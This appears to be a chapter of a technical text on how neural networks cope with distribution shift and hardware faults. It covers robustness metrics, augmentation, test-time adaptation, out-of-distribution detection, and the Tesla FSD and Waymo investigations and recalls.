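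A network's accuracy on familiar inputs does not always predict its accuracy on shifted ones. On the tumour task, models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at the new one. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model. The relationship between the two accuracies was also loose when Gaussian noise was added to CIFAR-10 images. On the wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed one linear trend and networks trained from scratch followed another, and the second trend explained only 54% of the variation.

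The link between accuracy and robustness may be weaker in vision-language models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 kinds of damage in which the two were only weakly correlated. In the LAION-C results, the two ViT-B networks are almost equally accurate on ordinary images but differ by 11 points on distorted ones.

### Effective robustness

If better networks generally do better on shifted images, a high shifted score does not prove that a training method made the network more robust. Effective robustness is the gain beyond what the line predicts:

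$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(A_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

where $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a network with that clean accuracy. In the example above, a network with 90% clean accuracy and 84% shifted accuracy has an effective robustness of 84 − 78.3 = 5.7 points.

*DINOv3* reports object detection scores on COCO-O, a set of images with six kinds of shift. A detector built on DINOv3 scored slightly higher on shifted images (66.4) than on ordinary ones (65.6), with an effective robustness of 36.8. The published figures are consistent with a baseline in which a typical detector keeps 45% of its ordinary score on shifted images, since 66.4 − 0.45 × 65.6 is about 36.9.

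A high effective robustness can be misleading on its own. With the same example line, a network with 60% clean and 55% shifted accuracy has an effective robustness of about 15 points, yet it is less accurate on both clean and shifted inputs than the network with 90% and 84%. The value also depends on which models define the line. If all of them were trained only on ImageNet, a network trained on web images may rise above the line because its training data included similar shifts.

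### Training on altered images

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of the images while keeping their labels. In place of the ordinary loss, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(f(t(x); w),\, y)\big]$$

where $t$ is a randomly chosen alteration, such as a crop or a change of colour, and $y$ is the correct label. The network cannot rely on a feature that the alteration often destroys, so it learns to use others. This is the same idea as flipping random bits during training, applied to the input instead of the weights.

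Training a network on the same distortions used in the test can greatly improve its accuracy. Li and colleagues trained the ViT-H network further on 336,000 ImageNet images with the six LAION-C distortions. Accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on images cut into vertical lines, and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics. On undistorted images in the same 16 classes, accuracy fell from 99.8% to 99.2%, so the error rate quadrupled from 0.2% to 0.8%. The drop could be larger on tasks that are harder even without distortions.

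The experiment was meant to show that the distorted images still contain enough information to classify, and Li and colleagues advise against using it to make networks robust. Networks that tolerate one kind of distortion often don't tolerate another. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not protect against other types, and training on several could slightly reduce performance. Li and colleagues cite evidence that some augmentation methods did well on ImageNet-C only because their alterations resembled its corruptions.

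Augmentation can also make results more predictable. On the tumour task, strong augmentation greatly reduced the differences between models at the new hospital.

### Broad pretraining

Pretraining on a large and varied collection of images exposes a network to many lighting conditions, cameras and styles before it learns the final task. This can widen the range of inputs it handles without lowering its accuracy on clean images. DINOv3 scored 1.1 points higher than its predecessor DINOv2 on ordinary ImageNet and 12.6 points higher on ObjectNet, though its larger size and changes in training contributed to these gains along with more varied images.

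The LAION-C results also call for caution. The ViT-B network trained on web images did worse than the one trained on a larger version of ImageNet, although their clean accuracy was equal. But the web-trained network divides images into patches 32 pixels wide, while the other uses patches 16 pixels wide. This difference may matter more than the training images when the distortion destroys fine detail.

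Miller and colleagues found that the effect of pretraining on effective robustness depended on the task. On CIFAR-10 and satellite images, networks pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift, so they were only as robust as their ordinary accuracy predicted. On wildlife photographs, they followed a clearly different line. Broad pretraining usually does not reduce clean accuracy, but its benefit under a particular shift has to be tested.

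### Averaging original and fine-tuned weights

Fine-tuning can narrow what a broadly trained network relies on. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* cites a study of 84 CLIP models in which fine-tuning could weaken their useful preference for shape. One remedy is to mix the weights before and after fine-tuning:

$$w_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,w_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

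Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original network, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network, so running it takes no extra computation.

Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of a shape signal and a contrast signal, and reports a pedestrian if the total is positive. The original network gives shape a weight of 1.0 and contrast a weight of 0.2. Fine-tuning on clear images has swapped these weights. A pedestrian in fog has a shape signal of 0.8 and a contrast signal of −0.5. A pedestrian in an odd pose on a clear day has a shape signal of −0.5 and a contrast signal of 0.8.

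| Weights (shape, contrast) | Pedestrian in fog | Odd pose, clear day |
|---|---|---|
| Original (1.0, 0.2) | 0.70 | −0.34 |
| Fine-tuned (0.2, 1.0) | −0.34 | 0.70 |
| Average (0.6, 0.6) | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Each network misses one pedestrian, and the average detects both. A real network does not compute a simple sum, so averaging the weights is not the same as averaging the outputs. Averaging the weights works only if the loss stays low all along the line between the two sets of weights. This is plausible when one network was trained starting from the other's weights. Two networks trained separately may use different neurons for the same job, and averaging their weights can produce a useless network.

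Networks with averaged weights can be accurate on both ordinary and shifted images. One large ConvNeXt network in the LAION-C tests started from a "soup", an average of several trained networks, according to its name. It scored 88.6% on ordinary ImageNet and 54.8% on LAION-C, compared with 88.6% and 57.3% for ViT-H. But the two designs differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how averaging affected accuracy. The soup also combined networks before fine-tuning, rather than averaging an original network with its fine-tuned version. A fair test would measure clean and shifted accuracy at several values of $\alpha$ and choose one without using the final shifted test set.

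### Adaptation during use

A deployed network can also adjust to the unlabeled images it receives, for example by normalizing its activations. In the toy classifier, fog reduced the first activation from 2.0 to 0.8. If fog reduces that activation to 40% of its usual size in every image, the system can measure the smaller spread over recent images and divide by 0.4. This restores the activation to 2.0, and the classifier detects the pedestrian again. However, a long stretch of empty road would also change the statistics, and the correction would then distort the activations for clear images.

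Other methods make the network more certain. They adjust some of its parameters to reduce the entropy of its prediction,

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability given to class $k$. Entropy is high when the probabilities are nearly equal and zero when one class has all of it. Lower entropy often goes with higher accuracy, but reducing it can also reinforce a mistake. In fog the toy classifier gives "empty road" a probability of 51.5%, and the quickest way to become more certain is to raise that figure. Many methods therefore make several altered copies of the image, discard the uncertain ones and adjust the network to the rest.

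Huang and colleagues compared more than 20 methods on CLIP. In the table, "natural shifts" is the average accuracy on ImageNetV2, sketches, difficult photographs and artistic renditions. All figures are percentages.

| Method | What it changes | Ordinary ImageNet | Natural shifts | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 66.7 | 57.2 | 25.5 |
| TPS | A small correction for each class | 70.3 | 63.0 | 27.4 |
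| OnZeta | Running estimate of how common each class is | 71.1 | 59.9 | 29.4 |
| BATCLIP | Normalization in both the image and text parts | 66.9 | 57.5 | 30.9 |
| ZERO | Nothing, but takes a vote among altered copies | 68.9 | 60.9 | 23.0 |
| R-TPT | Wording of the class descriptions, in numerical form | 68.7 | 59.6 | 4.5 |

None of these methods reduced accuracy on clean images, and most increased it, so part of the gain under shift is a general improvement. TPS added 3.6 points on clean images, 5.8 on natural shifts and 1.9 on ImageNet-C, so the accuracy gap between clean and corrupted images grew. R-TPT improved accuracy on natural shifts but reduced it to almost zero on damaged images.

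Methods that adjust normalization scored highest on ImageNet-C. The best was DeYO, which also checks whether a prediction depends on the arrangement of the image's parts. It scored 35.0%, recovering less than a quarter of the 41 points that CLIP had lost. On natural shifts, DeYO gained less than one point over CLIP without adaptation.

Errors from adaptation can also accumulate. Most prompt-based methods reset the network after every image. When Huang and colleagues ran one of them, TPT, without resets, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended at around 3%. Early mistakes changed the parameters, which led to more mistakes. Resetting prevents this but also discards anything useful the network learned from earlier images.

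The extra work also takes time. TPS needed 0.21 seconds per image and TPT 0.35, while a method that generates new images with a second network needed 21 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about six metres in 0.21 seconds, so even TPS and TPT may be too slow for driving at that speed without faster hardware.

### Simulated and real conditions

ImageNet-C simulates fog by laying a random cloud pattern over a photograph. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. If fog removes 2% of the remaining light per metre, about 82% of the light from a pedestrian 10 metres away reaches the camera, compared with 13% from one 100 metres away. Because the pattern doesn't account for distance, it can hide a near pedestrian and leave a distant one visible. The simulation also leaves out wet lenses, headlight glare and drivers who slow down.

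Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, compared simulated and physical changes to the same images. They used photographs that other researchers had displayed on a screen or printed and then recaptured with a camera under many settings. They tested 44 classifiers on 18 simulated versions of each original photograph. For each classifier, they ranked the images by how poorly it performed on the simulated versions, then checked which images it got wrong after the physical recapture.

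Under mild conditions, the 20% of images that looked riskiest in simulation included 67% of the real failures for screens and 45% for prints. Choosing 20% of images at random would find about 20% of the failures. Ranking images by the classifier's confidence in the clean image, which needs no simulation, found 58% and 36%. Simulation therefore adds useful information, but a tester who examined only the 20% ranked riskiest by simulation would miss a third of the screen failures and more than half of the print failures.

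In the most extreme print conditions, which Wei and colleagues define as those with average accuracy below 20%, the simulated ranking was barely better than a random order. It ranked an image that failed above one that survived 51% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order. The simulation was therefore least informative where the classifiers were least accurate. Indoor photographs of a screen or print also only approximate outdoor conditions, such as a street in winter.

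Overlap between training and test images also makes scores harder to interpret. LAION's images are closer to ImageNet-C than to LAION-C by a standard measure of distance between image collections (about 40 compared with 70). Training on foggy images is useful for a car that will drive in fog, but the network's score on such images then measures how well it handles familiar damage and gives little indication of how it would handle something new. Even LAION-C will lose its value as a test of unfamiliar damage if developers start training on it.

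Benchmark averages also depend on which corruptions the designers include and how they weight them. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs. Those frequencies are unknown, so mCE weights all corruptions equally. Frosted glass therefore counts as much as fog, although a car's camera rarely has frosted glass in front of it. An operator with local weather records could choose better weights for fog and snow, but would still have no weight for conditions that nobody has thought to test.

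## Deployed systems in unfamiliar conditions

Benchmark designers choose the damage and know the correct answer for every image, but conditions on public roads are uncontrolled, and most of the evidence comes from crash reports and recall notices. The network is also only one part of a driving system. Sensors record the scene, networks interpret the recording, and planning software determines what the car does. If a car hits another in fog, the camera image may have held no usable trace of the other car, the network may have failed to detect a visible car, or the planning software may have kept the car moving despite a correct detection. Training on more foggy images would help mainly in the second case.

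### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes by itself, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is software meant to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether this software works.

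NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes, and it covered about 2.4 million vehicles (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). By March 2026 the agency had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, according to its closing report on this first stage (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). It then began an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall, and widened the investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

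The March report found that in the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA still calls the defect "alleged" and believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Fox 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that six more crashes may be related. Tesla estimated after the fact that a newer version of the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes. Even if that is right, the update would have made no difference in the other six of those nine.

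The investigation has not yet distinguished sensor failure from network error. In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests for information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Among other things, the agency asked how far the system can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how many of the examples used to train and test the warning software show fog, glare or dust. Until Tesla's answers are public, we can't tell whether the training data lacked these conditions. It may include many examples of them, since NHTSA describes them as relatively common in driving. But even a network trained on many images of glare cannot recover the information lost when glare saturates a camera.

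Tesla has said a technique called direct photon counting removes the effect of glare, but in March NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of them to 23 September. The analysis was apparently still open in October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it, and it had not led to a recall.

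### Driverless cars in floods and closed lanes

Waymo's taxis have no driver, so they have to deal with unusual conditions on their own. On 20 April 2026, an empty one came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Floodwater swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Another empty Waymo had needed rescue from high water in the same city on 4 April. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles.

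Waymo's account suggests a planning failure, since the software had detected the water. But the word "potentially" leaves open the possibility that the network underestimated the danger. If losing the car is 1,000 times as bad as making a detour, the planner should turn back whenever the probability that the water is impassable exceeds about 0.1%. The published description is consistent with a network estimate of 5%, which should have made the planner turn back, and with one of 0.01%, which would have made driving on reasonable and meant that the error was in the network's estimate.

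Waymo cars also drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones on multiple occasions, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. A network that missed the signs or a planner that gave them too little weight could have caused these incidents. The cause field is blank in the July version of Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

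Waymo's school bus recall is a reason to be careful with a manufacturer's diagnosis, because either the diagnosis or the repair was incomplete. Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars which had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with flashing lights set off again too early. This also looks like a planning failure, because the cars had at first responded correctly to the bus. Waymo finished updating its fleet in November 2025. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, since most of the incidents had happened after it.

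### Crash counts without a denominator

Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes requires knowing how many miles FSD drove in poor visibility. The rate would be 0.9 per million miles if it had driven 10 million miles, and 0.009 if it had driven a billion. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by weather, so even a complete answer would not show the crash rate in fog.

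Crash figures are available for all conditions combined, and FSD's apparent advantage depends heavily on the comparison. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives Tesla's figure of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged. That is seven or eight times the company's estimate of 699,000 miles for the average US driver, but only 2.4 to 2.7 times the roughly 2.1 million miles for Teslas driven manually with safety features such as automatic braking. Neither comparison isolates bad visibility, and drivers may choose to switch FSD off in fog.

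Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026). That total isn't enough to judge how well its cars handle floods, which would require knowing how many times they encountered a flooded road.

The number of crashes is also uncertain. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends reports that investigators had not independently confirmed his account or established that poor visibility contributed to the crash.

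When the system warns in time and the driver brakes, nobody files a crash report, so crash reports overrepresent failed warnings. Suppose FSD meets dense fog 10,000 times and warns in time on 99% of those occasions. If a crash follows one in 1,000 timely warnings, and one in ten cases where the warning is late or missing, there would be about ten crashes of each kind. Half of the crash reports would then describe a failed warning, although the system failed only 1% of the time. The nine crashes show convincingly that FSD can fail without a timely warning, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens.

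### New hospitals and new scanners

Medical studies can provide the missing total needed to calculate an error rate. Researchers run a trained network on every image in a sample from another hospital, including those where nothing went wrong, and compare its answers with the recorded diagnoses.

*Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three US hospital systems. It measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from two of the systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health, reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana.

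Part of this drop came from an inflated starting figure. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. A network could tell which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, and ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. The pneumonia network could therefore score well by recognising the hospital, but this did not help in Indiana. When the researchers gave both training hospitals the same share of pneumonia cases, they found no significant drop in Indiana. The Indiana figure is also imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885) because only about 1% of the 3,807 images from there showed pneumonia.

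A medical imaging system can become much less accurate when scans come from a type of machine it was not trained on. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically Applicable Deep Learning for Diagnosis and Referral in Retinal Disease*, tested a system that reads three-dimensional eye scans and recommends how urgently a patient needs treatment. Its recommendations were wrong for 5.5% of 997 patients scanned with the type of machine used in training, and for 46.6% of 116 patients scanned with a different type.

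The developers could locate the problem because the system uses two networks. The first labels the tissues in the scan, and the second makes a recommendation from those labels. After the developers retrained only the first network with scans from the new machine, the error rate on that machine's scans was 3.4%, or four patients. The new scanner worked properly and the second network was sound, so the errors had come from the first network. Crash investigators can rarely isolate the source of an error this clearly.

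Both studies used stored images, so neither shows what happens when doctors can overrule the network. They are also eight years old, and networks pretrained on more varied images may lose less performance. But in both, testing at the original site did not reveal the drop.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The usual safeguard is to let a system refuse inputs that look unfamiliar. It computes an out-of-distribution score $s(x)$, a number meant to be higher the less an input resembles the training data, and accepts the network's answer only if the score is at most a threshold $\tau$. A simple score uses the network's own confidence:

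$$s(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the probability given to class $k$. For the clear image of a pedestrian, the toy classifier's scores of 1.3 and 1.0 give "pedestrian" a probability of 57.4%, so $s$ is 0.426. In fog the highest probability is 51.5% and $s$ is 0.485. A threshold of 0.45 accepts the clear image and refuses the foggy one.

However, a network's confidence is unreliable because it can be high even when the network is wrong. Suppose glare hides the pedestrian completely, so the first activation drops to 0 and the second rises to 3. The scores are then 0.9 for "pedestrian" and 1.8 for "empty road". The network assigns a 71% probability to "empty road", and $s$ is only 0.29, lower than for the clear image.

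Another kind of score measures how far the activations are from their usual values:

$$s(x) = (h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations in a late layer, $\mu$ is its average over the training images, and $\Sigma$ is the table of variances and covariances. Suppose the two toy activations vary independently in training, with averages of 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The clear image then scores 1 and the image with glare scores 17, so this method easily catches the glare that the other score misses. But it misses the fog, which the other score catches. The foggy image scores only 0.04 because its activations of 0.8 and 1.0 are close to their training averages.

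Suppose that scores for clear images are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for foggy images have the same spread but a mean of 2. A system that refuses images scoring above 1.645 refuses 5% of clear images (false alarms) and accepts 36% of foggy ones (misses). Out of 10,000 images, of which 100 are foggy, it refuses 495 clear images and 64 foggy ones, and accepts the other 36 foggy images. About eight in nine alarms are false because foggy images are rare, and detectors of bit flips produce many false alarms for the same reason.

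Researchers usually report the AUC of such a detector, here the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. In the example the AUC is 92%, even though the detector misses 36 foggy images in 100. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared many detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On images very unlike ImageNet's, such as close-ups of textures, the simple confidence score had an AUC of about 85%. ASH, a method that removes most of the activations in a late layer before computing the score, had about 96%. On objects that resemble ImageNet's classes but don't belong to them, the AUCs were only 76% for the confidence score and 78% for ASH.

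If the scores followed normal distributions of equal spread, as above, a detector with an AUC of 96% would catch about 80% of unfamiliar images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and one with an AUC of 78% would catch about 29%. These tests use new kinds of object, so they are weak evidence of how well a detector would work in fog, where the objects are familiar but hard to see.

A detector's score measures how unfamiliar an input is, which is only loosely related to whether the network will misclassify it. Since a network can recognise almost perfectly where an X-ray was taken, a sensitive detector might reject every image from a new hospital, including the many that the network would classify correctly.

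### Accuracy on accepted inputs

Abstaining does not change the network, so its benefit comes entirely from leaving out the less reliable answers. Two figures describe the result. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system accepts, and selective accuracy is the accuracy on those inputs:

$$\text{coverage} = P\big(s(x) \le \tau\big), \qquad \text{selective accuracy} = P\big(\text{correct} \mid s(x) \le \tau\big)$$

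Suppose the scores have the same distributions on a day when half the images are foggy, and the network is right on 98% of clear images and 60% of foggy ones, regardless of score.

| Threshold | Clear images refused | Foggy images accepted | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 100% | 79.0% |
| 1.645 | 5% | 36% | 65.6% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 50.0% | 92.0% |
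| 0 | 50% | 2% | 26.1% | 96.3% |

The system has to refuse almost three quarters of the images to bring accuracy close to its clear-weather level. On clear days, with a threshold of 1.645, accuracy on accepted images stays at 98%, but the system also refuses 5% of images, so it answers only 93.1% of all images correctly. A developer who reports only the 98% can claim that the safeguard has no effect on clean accuracy, which is true only if refusals are not counted.

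### Handing over, stopping and staying away

When a system refuses an input, the consequences depend on who takes over. In a hospital, a doctor can read the refused scan, and a delay of an hour is often acceptable. In a car travelling at 30 metres per second, however, a warning 90 metres before a collision gives the driver only three seconds, and a driver who has stopped paying attention may need most of that time to understand what is happening.

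Drivers must also notice the warning, but a more noticeable warning is more annoying when it is false. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. It has also asked Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections of poor visibility, with the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. Those numbers would show whether Tesla accepted more missed warnings in exchange for fewer false ones.

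A driverless car has nobody to take over, so its last resort is to stop, which is safe only in some places. WPXI, citing CNBC, reports that cameras recorded Waymo cars driving onto a flooded street in Austin and stalling there. Other drivers had to steer around them.

Refusing a trip before it starts can be safer. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps on the day of the San Antonio flood, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), and it paused service in the city for a time. This is also abstention, with the weather forecast in place of the out-of-distribution score and cancelled trips as the lost coverage. The network doesn't have to recognise deep water. But no forecast covers a sudden dust cloud or a police officer's hand signal, so the car still has to detect from its own sensors that something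 is wrong in those cases.

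## Hardware faults and shifted inputs together

Transient faults are so rare that they will seldom coincide with fog. But a permanently broken multiplier, or memory that runs below its rated voltage, causes errors in all weather, so every foggy image also passes through faulty hardware. The combined loss of accuracy may then be greater than the sum of the losses from fog and faults alone. If training a network to tolerate one disturbance doesn't help it tolerate the other, it may need separate training for each, which could reduce clean accuracy twice.

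### A two-by-two test

Researchers can measure the combined effect by testing one network in four conditions, with ordinary or shifted inputs on sound or faulty hardware. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy with neither disturbance, $A_S$ with the shift alone, $A_F$ with the faults alone and $A_{SF}$ with both. The extra damage is the combined loss minus the two separate losses:

$$I = (A_0 - A_{SF}) - (A_0 - A_S) - (A_0 - A_F) = A_S + A_F - A_0 - A_{SF}$$

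Suppose accuracy is 90% with neither disturbance, 75% with the shift, 85% with the faults and 60% with both. The separate losses are 15 and 5 points, so accuracy with both would be 70% if the losses added. The measured accuracy is 60%, so the combination causes an extra loss of 10 points.

The result is misleading when accuracy is close to guessing. If faults alone reduce a ten-class network to 10%, a shift can hardly reduce accuracy further, and $I$ is negative (−15 points in this example if accuracy with both is also 10%). The test should also use the same fault patterns with both sets of images. Otherwise, an unusually harmful pattern in one condition could be mistaken for an interaction.

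### Smaller margins as a possible cause

A shift can reduce the lead of the correct class without changing the prediction. In the toy classifier, thin fog that lowers the first activation from 2.0 to 1.5 gives scores of 1.05 for "pedestrian" and 0.90 for "empty road". The prediction is still right, but the lead has halved from 0.3 to 0.15. If a fault lowers the pedestrian weight from 0.5 to 0.38, the scores on the clear image are 1.06 and 1.00, so the network still detects the pedestrian. With both the fault and the fog, the scores are 0.87 and 0.90, and the network misses a pedestrian it would detect with either disturbance alone.

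Some extra damage would appear even if each disturbance subtracted a fixed amount from the lead. If the lead varies between images according to a normal distribution, the accuracies of 90% with neither disturbance, 75% with the shift and 85% with the faults correspond to average leads of 1.28, 0.67 and 1.04 standard deviations. The shift therefore reduces the average lead by 0.61 and the faults reduce it by 0.25. Subtracting both leaves 0.43, which corresponds to an accuracy of 66.6%. That is 3.4 points below the 70% expected from adding the two accuracy losses, or about a third of the extra damage in the example.

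Flipped exponent bits may behave differently. If a share $q$ of faults makes every answer wrong, regardless of its margin, and the rest have no effect, then $I = -q(A_0 - A_S)$. This is negative because a fault cannot make an answer wrong if the shift already has. Smaller margins should therefore matter most for frequent, limited errors, such as those in low-voltage memory. All of this is a hypothesis based on a toy classifier and an assumed distribution, not on measurements.

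There is some related theory. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, derive an upper limit on how far the lead can fall when both inputs and weights change. It includes a term proportional to the product of the two changes. A single multiplication shows where this term comes from. If the weight $w$ changes by $u$ and the activation $x$ changes by $e$, then

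$$(w+u)(x+e) - wx = we + ux + ue$$

In the example, the three terms are −0.25, −0.24 and +0.06. The product term reduces the damage to the pedestrian score, because fog also weakens the activation that the wrong weight multiplies. An upper limit must allow for a product term that adds to the damage, so the theorem does not show that real faults and shifts make each other worse.

### Zeroed weights and adversarial inputs

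*Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, August 2026) covers all four conditions, but with adversarial inputs instead of weather. An adversarial input is an image that an attacker has altered slightly, usually with the help of the network's gradients, to make the network answer wrongly. Dangarikar and Merkel trained small convolutional networks on MNIST digits using adversarial training, which adds such images to the training data. Their main attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes each pixel by up to 0.3 over 40 small steps, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

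They also pruned some of the networks and retrained them, then set random weights to zero in software. The table shows average accuracy over five runs, in percent. The last column gives $I$, calculated from the other figures.

| Weights pruned | Clean images, no faults | PGD images, no faults | Clean images, 40% of weights zeroed | PGD images, 40% of weights zeroed | Extra damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
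| 0% | 98.35 | 91.17 | 70.41 | 60.47 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 98.35 | 92.25 | 80.89 | 71.07 | 3.7 |
| 40% | 98.32 | 91.26 | 93.60 | 81.07 | 5.5 |
| 60% | 98.39 | 92.32 | 89.10 | 78.95 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 98.33 | 89.59 | 72.36 | 54.82 | 8.8 |

The extra damage is positive in every row, but this is weak evidence. Without pruning, the faults lowered clean accuracy from 98.35% to 70.41%, with a standard deviation of 31 points. Four runs at 84% and one at 15% would give about the same average and spread. With only five runs, the 95% margin of error on that average is about 39 points. The extra damage may vary less than this, because the same damaged networks were presumably tested on both kinds of image, but we can't tell how much less from the published averages.

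Its sign also depends on how one expects the losses to combine. Under the normal-distribution model, the attack and the faults together should have reduced the unpruned networks' accuracy to about 40%, but it was 60%. However, the model suits a single network better than an average over networks that differ this much. With 80% of the weights zeroed, the unpruned networks scored 11.80% on clean images and 11.33% on PGD images. The formula then gives −6.7 points, only because both scores are close to chance.

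Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that pruning did not significantly increase sensitivity to faults. The networks with 40% of their weights pruned did best, and their accuracy on clean inputs under faults had a standard deviation of only 1.36 points. However, the faults apparently removed a fixed share of the weights left after pruning, so the most heavily pruned networks would have lost only a fifth as many weights as the unpruned ones.

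The study also compares adversarial training with ordinary training, on clean images only. The adversarially trained networks began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than the others, and the gap became clear once more than 20% of the weights were zero. Dangarikar and Merkel plot this comparison but give no numerical values. They suggest that adversarial training moves the boundaries between classes away from the training images, and that zeroed weights push them back. They say their results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

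### Why an attack is a poor substitute for fog

Unlike weather, an attacker picks the most harmful change within a set limit. Suppose a neuron adds up the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.3 in the worst direction moves the sum by 2.35, while changing each by 0.3 in a random direction typically moves it by about 0.08. Fog isn't random, since it brightens whole regions at once, but it isn't chosen to defeat a particular network.

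An attacker can also compute a new attack on the damaged network, whereas the fault does not change the fog. An interaction measured with adversarial inputs could therefore be larger or smaller than the one a car would encounter. A network trained to resist small worst-case changes may still fail in dense fog, which can change pixels by far more than the attack's limit.

### Effects of adversarial training on fault tolerance

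Earlier studies also found that robustness to adversarial inputs does not make a network tolerate wrong weights. Tsai and colleagues attacked the inputs and weights of small digit classifiers at the same time. The adversarially trained network was less robust to weight changes than the ordinary one, and training against weight changes made a network only slightly more robust to altered inputs. Training against both, by adding a penalty based on their theorem to adversarial training, improved the overall score, which combines accuracy over many sizes of both changes, by about 24%.

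In *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (2019), Duddu, Pillai and colleagues, some of whom developed two-phase training, mostly infer fault tolerance from the generalization gap. The earlier tests with dead neurons showed that this gap is a poor substitute for fault injection. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 9.26 points after ordinary training and 17.22 after adversarial training. When adversarial training used a quarter of the attack strength, the gap was 8.19 points, so even by this measure weak adversarial training did no harm.

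In one direct test, raising the share of zeroed parameters from 50% to 90% lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 26.93%, compared with 1.14% for a network trained with a regularization penalty. The penalty itself helps against zeroed weights, so the test doesn't show that adversarial training is worse than ordinary training. It also leaves out the accuracy lost from zeroing the first 50% of parameters.

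Adversarial training lowered this network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 86.24% to 76.04% and probably did not improve its fault tolerance.

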